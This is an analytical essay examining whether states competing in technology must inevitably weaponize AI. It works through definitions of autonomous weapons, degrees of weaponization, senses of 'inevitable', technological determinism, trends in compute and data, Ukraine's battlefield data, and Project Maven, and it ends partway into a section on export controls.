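# Is the weaponization of AI inevitable when states compete for a lead in science and technology?

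## The claim and the background it assumes

The weaponization of artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of AI into the means of attack, from software that proposes targets to weapons that select and strike them. Armed forces have automated parts of this work for decades. Recent advances in AI allow machines to do more in combat, and governments now pursue a lead in the field, alone and in alliances, as a source of both wealth and military strength. A widely repeated argument holds that as long as states compete in science and technology, they will keep weaponizing AI, whatever any of them would prefer.

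The plainest published statement of the argument is in *The Weaponization Of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2019 Forbes article by Jayshree Pandya, who runs the company Risk Group. The website Cognitive World republished it in 2020. Pandya wrote that when nations "individually and collectively" pursue a scientific and technological edge harder, "the further weaponization of AI is inevitable", and she repeated this almost word for word near the end. She named as drivers the rapid gains in computing power, memory, big data and high-speed communication, which had set off a rush of investment and a hunt for AI chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, also published in January 2019, traced the surge of interest in AI since about 2010 to similar causes: large data sources, better machine-learning methods and more processing power.

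Pandya then closed by writing that "it is time for a pause" and arguing that the ability to build such weapons does not mean that anyone should build them. This appeal is hard to reconcile with her claim that weaponization is inevitable, because a pause can only help if states are able to choose not to continue. Perhaps she meant only that weaponization will happen if nobody intervenes. The news site OODA Loop softened the claim in this way when it summarised her article, writing that an AI arms race makes weaponization "seem inevitable".

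Four years before Pandya, AI researchers had used nearly the same word, but conditionally. At a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signatories; the total later passed 34,000. The signatories wrote that if "any major military power pushes ahead" with AI weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable". They thought that first push could still be prevented, and they asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

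The unconditional version of the claim has since become common. In April 2026 Palantir, an American software company that sells to armed forces and so has a stake in the answer, posted a 22-point manifesto online. DW quoted its central line on the subject: "The question is not whether AI weapons will be built". An AFP report of November 2026, published by Gulf News as *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), conceded that autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread use but said, in its own words, that "the spread is inevitable".

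### Machine learning

AI has no single agreed definition. The *Glossary* of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the common meaning as the capability of a non-human system to do things that people usually think require human intelligence. Most recent progress comes from machine learning, one branch of the field. Engineers who want a program to recognise tanks in photographs could try to write rules for what a tank looks like, but the rules would fail when a bush hid part of the tank. In machine learning they instead build a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, called parameters, and feed it photographs that people have already labelled. The program produces a guess for each photograph, and a training procedure measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would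 have reduced it. After enough rounds, the program can classify new photographs.

Ben Buchanan summarizes this in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The sentence also explains Pandya's list of drivers. Training takes a great deal of compute, the processing capacity used to train or run AI systems. Memory keeps the parameters and data within reach of the processors, and fast connections move data between machines. More of each generally yields a more capable system. But Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that AI systems are prone to fail in settings unlike those they were designed for, and that a battlefield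 offers poor data and an enemy trying to deceive the machine.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes how such a weapon works. It carries a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the shape, infrared signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, and it strikes when its sensors detect a match. The person who activates the weapon can therefore choose the kind of target, the area and the duration, but cannot know in advance what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

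A weapon can meet this definition without AI. Landmines do, and so do the close-in gun systems that the US Navy has carried on its ships since the 1980s to shoot down incoming missiles. According to the ICRC, armed forces have typically used such systems, apart from mines, against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians and nearly always with a supervisor who could step in. Machine learning could allow weapons to work in open and changing surroundings and to pick out individual people, which Blanchard and Bruun identify as the main worry in the policy debate. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones whose operators choose every target, and missiles that steer themselves to a target a person has already picked.

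Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon officials, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that autonomy is a spectrum. They say the useful question about a weapon is how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets, and that AI on board a weapon needs to be narrow and well bounded. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have no clear use on board weapons yet.

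A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish it from an autonomous weapon system by following the stages of an attack. Commanders set goals, staff list targets and match weapons to them, forces carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the damage. An autonomous weapon system operates only during the strikes. Decision-support software can operate at nearly every stage, for instance by flagging a person as a possible target because their movements resemble those of known suspects.

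An autonomous weapon system that classifies a civilian as a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same error in decision-support software causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. This safeguard is weaker than it appears when operators trust the machine over their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Some machines can also work either way. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires without waiting for the operator.

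### The states that matter most

The argument depends on the conduct of a few states. The United States and China matter because they are the leading contenders in AI. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, treats them as roughly comparable powers whose defence policies depend heavily on each other, so if one state's advances drive another's, the effect should be visible between them. States also compete jointly. In October 2026, the arms company Anduril presented three new autonomous systems in Sydney under AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

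Russia and Ukraine matter because they are at war, which gives each an incentive to use whatever works now. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can find its own target does not need the link. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that these incentives will end human targeting altogether.

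Israel is important mainly for its AI decision-support systems. In a study of the autonomous weapons industry published in *AI*, Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) examine two Israeli targeting platforms, Lavender and Gospel, and report critics' charge that human review of the output often lasted only a few seconds. Israel and the United States fought Iran together in 2026. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in that war, and cited this as an example of AI's growing role in generating targets.

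The United States and Russia also carry weight in diplomacy. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a determined objector can hold up the rest. Raphael Kahan (2026), in *ברית מפתיעה* ("A Surprising Alliance"), relays a Washington Post report that both countries worked to delete central clauses from a draft text, including a requirement for human approval before an attack.

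### The argument in five premises

Pandya moves from competition to weaponization in one sentence. The step needs support, and the wider debate supplies it. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Growing compute, memory and data make AI weapons feasible and cheap.
2. A national effort to lead in AI yields military AI.
3. Rivals react to each other's advances.
4. No state can safely hold back alone.
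5. No agreement can hold them all back.

Therefore, the further weaponization of AI is inevitable.

Premise 1 concerns supply. Its best-known version comes from the signatories of the 2015 letter, who predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They reasoned that autonomous weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, unlike nuclear weapons, which need scarce material and a large industrial plant. They therefore expected that every significant military power could mass-produce autonomous weapons, and that terrorists and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market.

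Premise 2 connects the civilian economy to the armed forces. AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, and Scharre compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. A government that pays for AI research to raise productivity also ends up with engineers, chips and software that its armed forces can use. On this view, a general push for technological leadership will produce the ingredients for AI weapons even if the state has not decided at the outset to build them.

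Premise 3 moves the argument from ability to motive. When one state arms for its own safety, its neighbours may become less safe and arm in turn, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Fear of a rival's programme can be enough to make a state arm. Scharre recalls that worries about French work on poison gas helped push Germany toward chemical weapons in the First World War, after which soldiers on both sides suffered more and neither army gained much.

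Premise 4 adds that a state which declines to react will be worse off. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked what a country whose machines still only assist people should do if its competitors hand decisions to machines that decide faster, even if they decide badly. Palantir argues in its manifesto that such a country should build AI weapons. According to Fortune (2026), the company warned that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about them.

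Premise 5 rules out the remaining alternative, which is collective restraint. States that find it too risky to hold back alone might still do so together, as competing firms do when a regulator binds them all. Scharre gives the example of stock exchanges, where automated trading can make prices crash suddenly and regulators impose "circuit breakers" that halt trading. States have no such regulator, so they would have to bind themselves. Each would want to know that the others were complying, which is difficult because AI systems, unlike ships or ballistic missiles, are hard to count.

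The first two premises, if true, show only that states will be able to build AI weapons, and states do not build everything they can. Premises 3 and 4 explain why states would feel pressure to build them. Yet even a state that could never safely hold back alone might do so under a treaty that bound its rivals, so the word "inevitable" depends on premise 5. The signatories of the 2015 letter disagree with Palantir about that premise. They shared the view that these weapons would be cheap and that if one power pushed ahead, others would follow, but they pointed to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and concluded that governments should agree on a ban before the race began.

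## What counts as weaponization and what "inevitable" can mean

The claim that the weaponization of AI is inevitable is easy to defend if "weaponization" and "inevitable" are defined loosely. In the article that Cognitive World republished, Pandya's examples of weaponization range from fire-and-forget missiles to the automation of personnel systems and equipment maintenance. If maintenance software counts, armed forces weaponized AI some time ago, and hardly anyone would call for a pause because of it. It would take a separate argument to show that the weapons that frighten her, which select and attack people by themselves, are inevitable.

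It is hard to say what counts as weaponization partly because AI is a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) points out that AI does not much resemble a specific weapon. Armies put engines in both ambulances and tanks, so it makes little sense to ask whether they have weaponized the engine. With AI, too, it is more useful to ask how far they have weaponized it.

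### Degrees of weaponization

One way to measure this is by what a person still has to do before a strike happens.

1. Logistics and analysis: software forecasts demand for spare parts or sorts satellite images, and people take every step that leads to a strike.
2. Target recommendation: software proposes targets and a person must choose each one, though the machine may then steer the weapon to it.
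3. Human-supervised engagement: the machine selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
4. Engagement without further human action: once someone has activated the machine, it selects targets and fires, and nobody supervises it.
5. Machine control of whole operations: software decides what to attack, in what order and with which weapons, across a campaign or a large part of one.

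In the strict sense, weaponization means building AI into the means of attack, which begins with target recommendation. The scale also includes logistics and analysis because looser versions of the claim that weaponization is inevitable include them.

American policy makes similar distinctions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in American forces, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a weapon that looks for any tank of a given model is autonomous. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an attack.

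The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) matches these categories to the popular phrases: a human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. It also reported that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapon systems in its inventory, although the Navy has had automatic guns at sea for decades. The primer doesn't count those guns because it reserves the term for weapons with the human out of the loop, whereas the directive's definition expressly includes supervised weapons.

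American policy does not forbid the fourth degree, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed human-in-the-loop requirement a myth. The Defense Department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

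The fifth degree fits the official categories poorly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multistep actions and offer commanders courses of action. The directive classifies individual weapon systems, so it has no obvious category for software that coordinates many weapons but is not itself a weapon.

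Orders can also change how autonomous a weapon is. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups, but according to Just Security the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. A commander who dropped that rule would have a more autonomous weapon with the same hardware. The Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 drone likewise says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Outsiders who inspected such a drone could learn its capabilities, but not necessarily which of them its users had allowed.

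### Four hard cases

An automatic gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship is a human-supervised weapon. It may not be weaponized AI, since such a gun can track incoming missiles with radar and fixed rules. The Department of Defense exempts such weapons from senior review if they defend a crewed ship or a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks and target objects rather than people. Someone who argues that autonomy in weapons is inevitable can correctly cite this gun, but it shows little about whether weapons that search for and attack people in a town are inevitable.

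The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would probably not apply to software that only lists people for an officer to approve as targets. Such software is still part of the means of attack because it influences whom the officer considers. How far it displaces human judgement depends on how carefully the officer reviews the names. An officer who checks every name against other intelligence is still choosing targets, but one who approves each name after a few seconds, as critics allege happened with Israel's Lavender system, has little more than a veto. That practice is close to supervised engagement, even though no weapon fires by itself.

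A general model that finds flaws in other people's software is harder to classify. Its maker may intend it for repairing code, but an intruder can use the same discoveries to break in. American policy on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities altogether. At the other extreme, *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a definition that would cover the model as soon as it could produce working attacks. Under this definition, people weaponize an AI system when they deliberately use it to harm bodies, property, computer systems or minds, or to gain an "asymmetric advantage" over an opponent in war. Using it to make either much easier also counts, as does a system's immediate ability to do any of these things, whatever its developer intended.

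Gupta and Reddie proposed this definition as an alternative to sorting AI systems by size. An executive order under President Biden singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and American export controls restrict chips by their performance. Officials like such thresholds because they can count chips and license shipments, while intentions and battlefield uses are hard to measure. But a size threshold misses small systems built for one military task. Ukrainian forces use modest onboard computers to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train software that finds radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A size threshold can also catch a huge model that has no plausible misuse.

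Effect is clearly the better test for targeting software. But a definition that includes bare capability nearly makes weaponization inevitable by definition. If a general model is weaponized once it can do harm, ordinary progress in programming tools weaponizes AI without any government deciding to do so, and restraint by armed forces could not prevent it. The phrase "asymmetric advantage" is also broad, since Gupta and Reddie intend it to cover some intelligence and logistics software. Because the question is about what states will do, the definition should require someone to act. Under the narrower definition, a model that can find flaws is a potential weapon, and it is weaponized when someone builds it into an attack.

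That also settles the case of a civilian drone that can follow a moving object, such as one that films a cyclist. It is not a weapon while it is unarmed. Gupta and Reddie would ask how much work it takes to convert, and they exclude a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets. The tracking drone is closer to counting as a weapon, because a soldier could attach an explosive and point the tracker at a truck. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, used quadcopters with more capable software. According to Just Security, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio link and detonate on impact. These drones belong at the second degree because people chose the targets, but they would belong at the fourth if the operators had let the software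 choose.

### Four senses of "inevitable"

Sometimes "inevitable" means only that something has already happened. Nobody can undo the first use of a weapon, but that does not mean the use had to happen or that it will spread. Pandya writes of "further" weaponization, so past examples alone cannot establish her claim.

Others use "inevitable" to mean very likely. A forecaster who puts the chance of weaponization at 95 percent has probably assumed that governments will keep behaving much as they do now. If they behaved differently, the figure might be 60 percent. A high probability is therefore a poor reason to give up on changing how governments behave.

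Conditional inevitability means that an outcome follows if a stated condition holds, as in the 2015 letter's warning about what would happen if a major power pushed ahead. Some conditions are easier to change than others. States that have no treaty on AI weapons could, at least in principle, agree to one, but it is far harder to imagine them ceasing to compete at all.

Unconditional inevitability, the strongest sense, means that the outcome occurs no matter what combination of available options states choose. A single available combination that avoids the outcome would refute the claim. People can still disagree about which options are available. For example, a sceptic might say that a treaty was never a real option if no state could check whether the others were keeping it.

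### What one state cannot do and what all states cannot do

People who argue that the weaponization of AI is inevitable often note that no single state can stop it, and conclude that nothing can. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide in secret whether to build AI weapons, and each will build them only if it expects the other to.

| | B arms | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A arms** | Both have AI weapons | Only A has them |
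| **A holds back** | Only B has them | Neither has them |

Suppose each state expects the other to arm, so both do. If only A had held back, B would still have AI weapons, and vice versa. Neither state could have prevented weaponization alone, but together they could have by both holding back, which is the bottom right-hand cell. If each had expected the other to hold back, neither would have armed.

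If no state can prevent weaponization through its own choice, given what the others do, it is a logical mistake to conclude that the states could not prevent it together. Four people can carry a piano down a flight of stairs even though none of them could do it alone.

Some senior American defence leaders have made a statement of the first kind. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This claim is conditional, so it leaves open what America would do if no competitor built them. If a rival's leaders thought the same way about America, the two sides' views would be consistent with both having the weapons and with neither having them.

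The example is too optimistic in one respect, because a state may want AI weapons for the advantage they would bring even when its rival has none. The two states would then need some way to bind themselves to restraint. The example is too pessimistic in another respect, because if B could see A holding back and would do the same, A could keep both of them out of the race on its own.

### Technological determinism

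A defender of inevitability can accept all this and still argue that states that choose restraint will not last. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely on its own and shapes society more than society steers it. Scholars mostly use the phrase as a criticism, but in 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version with a specific mechanism, which he called military–economic adaptationism.

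The mechanism resembles natural selection. Societies differ in their technologies and the institutions that go with them, and they compete for wealth and security with no higher authority to keep the peace. A society with a less effective combination tends to lose territory or wealth to its rivals unless it copies them. For example, a kingdom whose nobles despise cannon and refuse to buy any can keep its customs until a neighbour uses cannon to breach its walls. After enough such episodes, nearly every surviving power has cannon, including those whose rulers would have preferred a world without them.

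Dafoe accepts that people make technological choices. He argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale they study. A historian who studies one laboratory sees engineers, officials and customers arguing over a design that could have turned out otherwise, while someone who compares many societies over centuries sees them converge on whatever helps them survive. Dafoe treats military and economic competition as a special case of a broader process of selection, which can also include the social pressures his critics emphasise.

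Applied to AI, this is a much better argument than the slip from one state to all states. It explains why good intentions, or even a treaty, might not be enough. If a state that cheats gains a decisive advantage, the states that comply will lose or leave, and the treaty will collapse. But the conclusion holds only if competition continues without effective limits, AI weapons give their owners a real advantage, and states benefit from cheating on agreements. The argument also doesn't show when weaponization would happen. States could hold back for decades even if the tendency prevails over centuries, and the pressure on them to adopt new technology is stronger in some periods than in others.

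One objection is that automation may not give an army an advantage. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds in favourable institutional conditions which war may not provide, and that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to hinder ambitious military automation. If so, an army that automated too much could fall behind its rivals. The objection is strong against machine control of whole operations, where software would have to cope with an enemy's deliberate surprises for weeks. It is much weaker against software that recommends targets, which armed forces already use in war.

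Other critics dispute that armies adopt weapons because they work. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* traces American enthusiasm for new weapons to planners who underestimate how long projects will take, a "can-do" culture that discourages doubt, competition between the services, and programme managers who oversell their projects to win money. In peacetime, then, an army may buy a weapon because it believes in it, long before the weapon is tested against an enemy. This counts against the idea that foreign competition alone decides what gets built. But it also means that a country might keep building AI weapons for domestic reasons even if its rivals stopped, although its own government could do something about those reasons.

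Dotson (2015) belongs to a tradition of scholars who see determinism as undemocratic, because citizens who think a technology is unavoidable have no reason to debate it. He studies the social processes that lead people to this belief. Explaining where a belief comes from cannot show that it is false, and Dafoe's mechanism would affect a society even if nobody there had heard of it. Whether the belief also helps cause the race is a separate question.

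The case for social choice is strongest on the question of which weapon design survives. Competition may reward a drone that still hits its target after jamming cuts the radio link, but an army can get one in several ways. It can let the drone choose its own target, or have an operator pick the target before the link fails, as the Ukrainian operators did in Spiderweb. If both designs work well enough, competition does not determine which one is used, so a government can choose.

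### The idle argument

Suppose the determinist is right and existing causes have already fixed the outcome. According to the ancient idle argument, which Cicero recorded in *On Fate*, there is then no point in trying to change it. For example, if you are ill and fated either to recover or not to recover, calling a doctor is pointless because it will make no difference either way.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that some things are fated together. You may be fated to recover from an illness only because you are also fated to call a doctor. An outcome can be determined and still depend on what you do.

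AI weapons would likewise reach the battlefield through the decisions of parliaments that fund them, engineers who agree to build them, and generals who order them fielded. A determinist can hold that earlier causes fixed all these decisions and still accept that different decisions would have led to a different result. Unconditional inevitability requires more than determinism, because the result must stay the same across all the choices that states could jointly make.

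Dafoe's mechanism supports a limited version of the idle argument. An engineer who refuses to work on a weapon may find that a colleague takes the job, and a small state that abstains may change nothing about what the great powers do. Each refusal may well be futile on its own. But concluding that all the engineers, or all the states, would also fail together repeats the mistake in the piano example.

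The five degrees of weaponization and four senses of "inevitable" combine into twenty claims, and a person could accept some and reject others. Each entry below gives the conditions under which the claim would be true.

| Degree of weaponization | Already happened | Very likely | Conditionally inevitable | Unconditionally inevitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and analysis | Armed forces use AI for this work | Its use keeps growing | It follows wherever civilian AI is useful to an army | No joint policy could keep such tools out of armed forces |
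| Target recommendation | Forces have struck targets that software proposed | Many more forces adopt it | It follows if sensors gather more than staff can read | States could not limit it even by acting together |
| Human-supervised engagement | Forces have supervised weapons that use AI | Such weapons spread beyond defence against missiles | It follows if attacks become too fast for people to answer | No agreement could confine such weapons to narrow uses |
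| Engagement without further human action | Forces have used such weapons in combat | Major powers field them in large numbers | It follows if jamming persists and no treaty binds rivals | No workable agreement is open to states |
| Machine control of whole operations | A force has handed a campaign to software | Commanders come to trust software that far | It follows if forces under human command keep losing | States could not keep people in command even if all wished to |

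## How computing power, memory and data make AI weapons possible

The argument's first premise is that growth in computing power, memory and data makes AI weapons feasible and cheap. How far this is true depends on the weapon. A drone that recognises a tank needs very little computing power but thousands of pictures of tanks, whereas software that helps a headquarters plan a campaign may need a data centre.

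### Compute and memory

An AI system needs computing power both to train its model and to run it. Training a large model often takes thousands of chips working for weeks or months. Running the trained model, called inference, takes far less computing power each time but continues for as long as people use the model. An army can therefore train a model at home and, if the model is small enough, copy it onto much weaker machines at the front.

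Memory sets a different limit, because chips have to hold a model's parameters while it runs. If each parameter takes two bytes, a model with 5 million parameters fits into 10 megabytes, about as much as three phone photographs. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2 terabytes, so engineers have to spread it over many chips. Memory speed also matters. The chips fetch parameters from memory again for every word or part of a word that a language model writes, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. In November 2026 the research institute Epoch AI began to include memory and the links between chips, as well as raw speed, in its measure of inference capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, against 2.6-fold for compute alone.

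Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the compute used to train the leading AI models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year, partly because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance each year. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

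### Leading and following

Staying in front is thus getting more expensive, but repeating what someone else has already achieved is getting much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

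The fall is steepest just after a score first becomes possible, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates from earlier studies discussed in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

The 13-fold figure is only a rough guide to the cost of weapons. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and a good score in chess or physics is weak evidence that a model can find a camouflaged gun in the rain. The figure also leaves out other weapon costs, such as sensors, the airframe and testing. It is most relevant to decision-support software, some of which now uses the same kind of language model.

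Falling prices help states that are behind. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less on several measures. Anyone can download such models, so a state that loses the race to lead could still have much of what the leader had a year or so earlier.

### Small models on board

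The largest AI models are unsuitable for many weapons. A drone has a small battery and can carry little weight, it may have a fraction of a second to react, and jamming can cut it off from a distant data centre. Its job is also narrow, and a model that only has to find vehicles in video can be tiny because it doesn't have to cover subjects such as law or chemistry.

The small models that Ukrainian forces use have millions of parameters and run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer that Gupta and Reddie rate as roughly 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip. Models of this kind still make a difference in combat. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, write that a large share of drone missions fail because of electronic warfare and other countermeasures, but that success rates are improving rapidly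 as specialised vision models come into use.

The fivefold yearly growth of the leading models hardly matters for weapons like these. If every company stopped training larger models, armed forces could still put target recognition on drones with the chips and methods they already have. Premise 1 is strongest for these weapons, although "feasible" does not mean reliable, and a small model's performance is limited by the examples it learned from.

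### The shortage of military data

The internet has many photographs of cats and cars for training AI, but few of camouflaged artillery seen from a moving drone at dusk. Armed forces record such data but often fail to keep it. According to Steckler and Winter-Levy, American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the chief technology officer of the Naval Surface Forces said the navy captures "minuscule percentages" of it. Large language models have a similar gap because they were trained mostly on the open internet, not on combat records. Developers can generate artificial examples, which are improving quickly but do not yet replace real ones.

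Ukraine has battlefield data that others lack, and on 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its defence minister, announced that the country would open this data to allies and companies for training AI. The data included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). DW put the collection at more than two million hours of drone footage, or 228 years, growing by over five terabytes a day. Fedorov wanted to develop AI models for Ukraine's own use faster and to give autonomous systems a larger role in the war.

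Ukraine lets its partners train models on its battlefield data but not take the data away. Steckler and Winter-Levy see this as a way to keep leverage, because a partner who leaves loses access to new footage, and Ukraine's defence ministry can withdraw permission at any time. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Britain signed up in August as the first foreign partner on Avengers AI Labs, the ministry's training platform. The ministry says that systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time.

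The platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). The raw footage is far larger. At 30 frames a second, two million hours of video contain about 216 billion frames, or some 43,000 for each annotated one. Not every frame needs a label, since neighbouring frames look almost alike, but labelling is still harder than recording because it requires people who can tell a real gun from a decoy.

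The advantage may not last. Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that battlefield data lose value as conflicts change, and a model that learned to find Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields could do badly in a naval war in the Pacific. Russia is also collecting battlefield data. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a report from Russian state media, describes a Russian defence ministry platform that gives drone developers combat data to train AI, with more than 40 organisations already taking part.

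### Project Maven

Armed forces can be short of labelled data and still have far more video than people can watch. Suppose an army keeps 50 single-camera drones in the air around the clock. They record 1,200 hours of video a day. If an analyst can watch six hours attentively in a daily shift, 100 analysts can watch 600 hours a day, which leaves a backlog of 219,000 hours after a year.

The army could double its staff of analysts, or it could use software to scan all the footage and flag the moments when a vehicle or a person appears. If the software flags a twentieth of the footage, ten analysts can watch the 60 flagged hours each day. The risk is that nobody will notice what the software missed in the other 1,140 hours.

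In Iraq and Afghanistan, some American drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Satellites make this backlog worse. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. At that rate, Maxar's customers would need about 31,000 analysts to review each day's imagery within a day.

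The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to search drone video for objects. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, this was described as "a simple and narrow idea, in public at least." Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, had the larger purpose of making American decisions so fast that a major adversary could not keep pace.

Google supplied early algorithms for Project Maven and withdrew after its employees protested in 2018, but the project continued. According to Lawfare, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Palantir meanwhile built the display platform that became the Maven Smart System.

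That platform now does much more than sort video. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result in the same program. Language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, answer users' plain-English questions about the data and suggest courses of action.

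In less than ten years, Maven has moved up the scale of weaponization from analysis to target recommendation. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's stated growth rate that it now has about 80,000. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing weapons fire.

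In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. These figures don't measure how many of the targets were the right ones or how long anyone spent checking each one.

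### From possible to actual

Cheap computing power, memory and data make AI weapons possible, but they do not cause anyone to build them. Every stage of Maven's growth needed an official who wanted it and a budget to pay for it. The backlog of video made the software attractive, but the Pentagon could have limited its use to finding missing soldiers or counting refugees.

Comparing the countries supports this objection. Ukraine cannot build a leading AI model, yet it uses AI in combat drones on a large scale because it is fighting for survival. Britain, France and Japan have larger economies and serious technical communities, but none faces a comparable need. If supply mattered most, the use of AI weapons would follow the distribution of data centres much more closely than it does.

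*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) lists five conditions under which rivals can trap themselves in an outcome that leaves them all worse off, and the supply of chips or data is not among them. Two of the conditions are that each rival does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, and that nobody can easily enforce restraint.

Supply still affects the decision, because states need less motive to build a cheaper weapon. An army that would never pay a million dollars for a drone that finds its own target may well pay a thousand. Low cost also brings in smaller states and armed groups that could not otherwise afford to take part. Where the motive already exists, as it does in Ukraine, a cheap part can be all that was missing. So premise 1 makes weaponization more likely and puts it within reach of more states and groups.

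### Export controls

The most advanced chips are scarce and easy to count, which gives governments a way to intervene and may help them check compliance with an agreement. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department tried to slow China's military modernization by restricting exports of chips above set limits on total processing power and on the speed at which chips exchange data. The second limit matters because developers train the largest models on thousands of linked chips.

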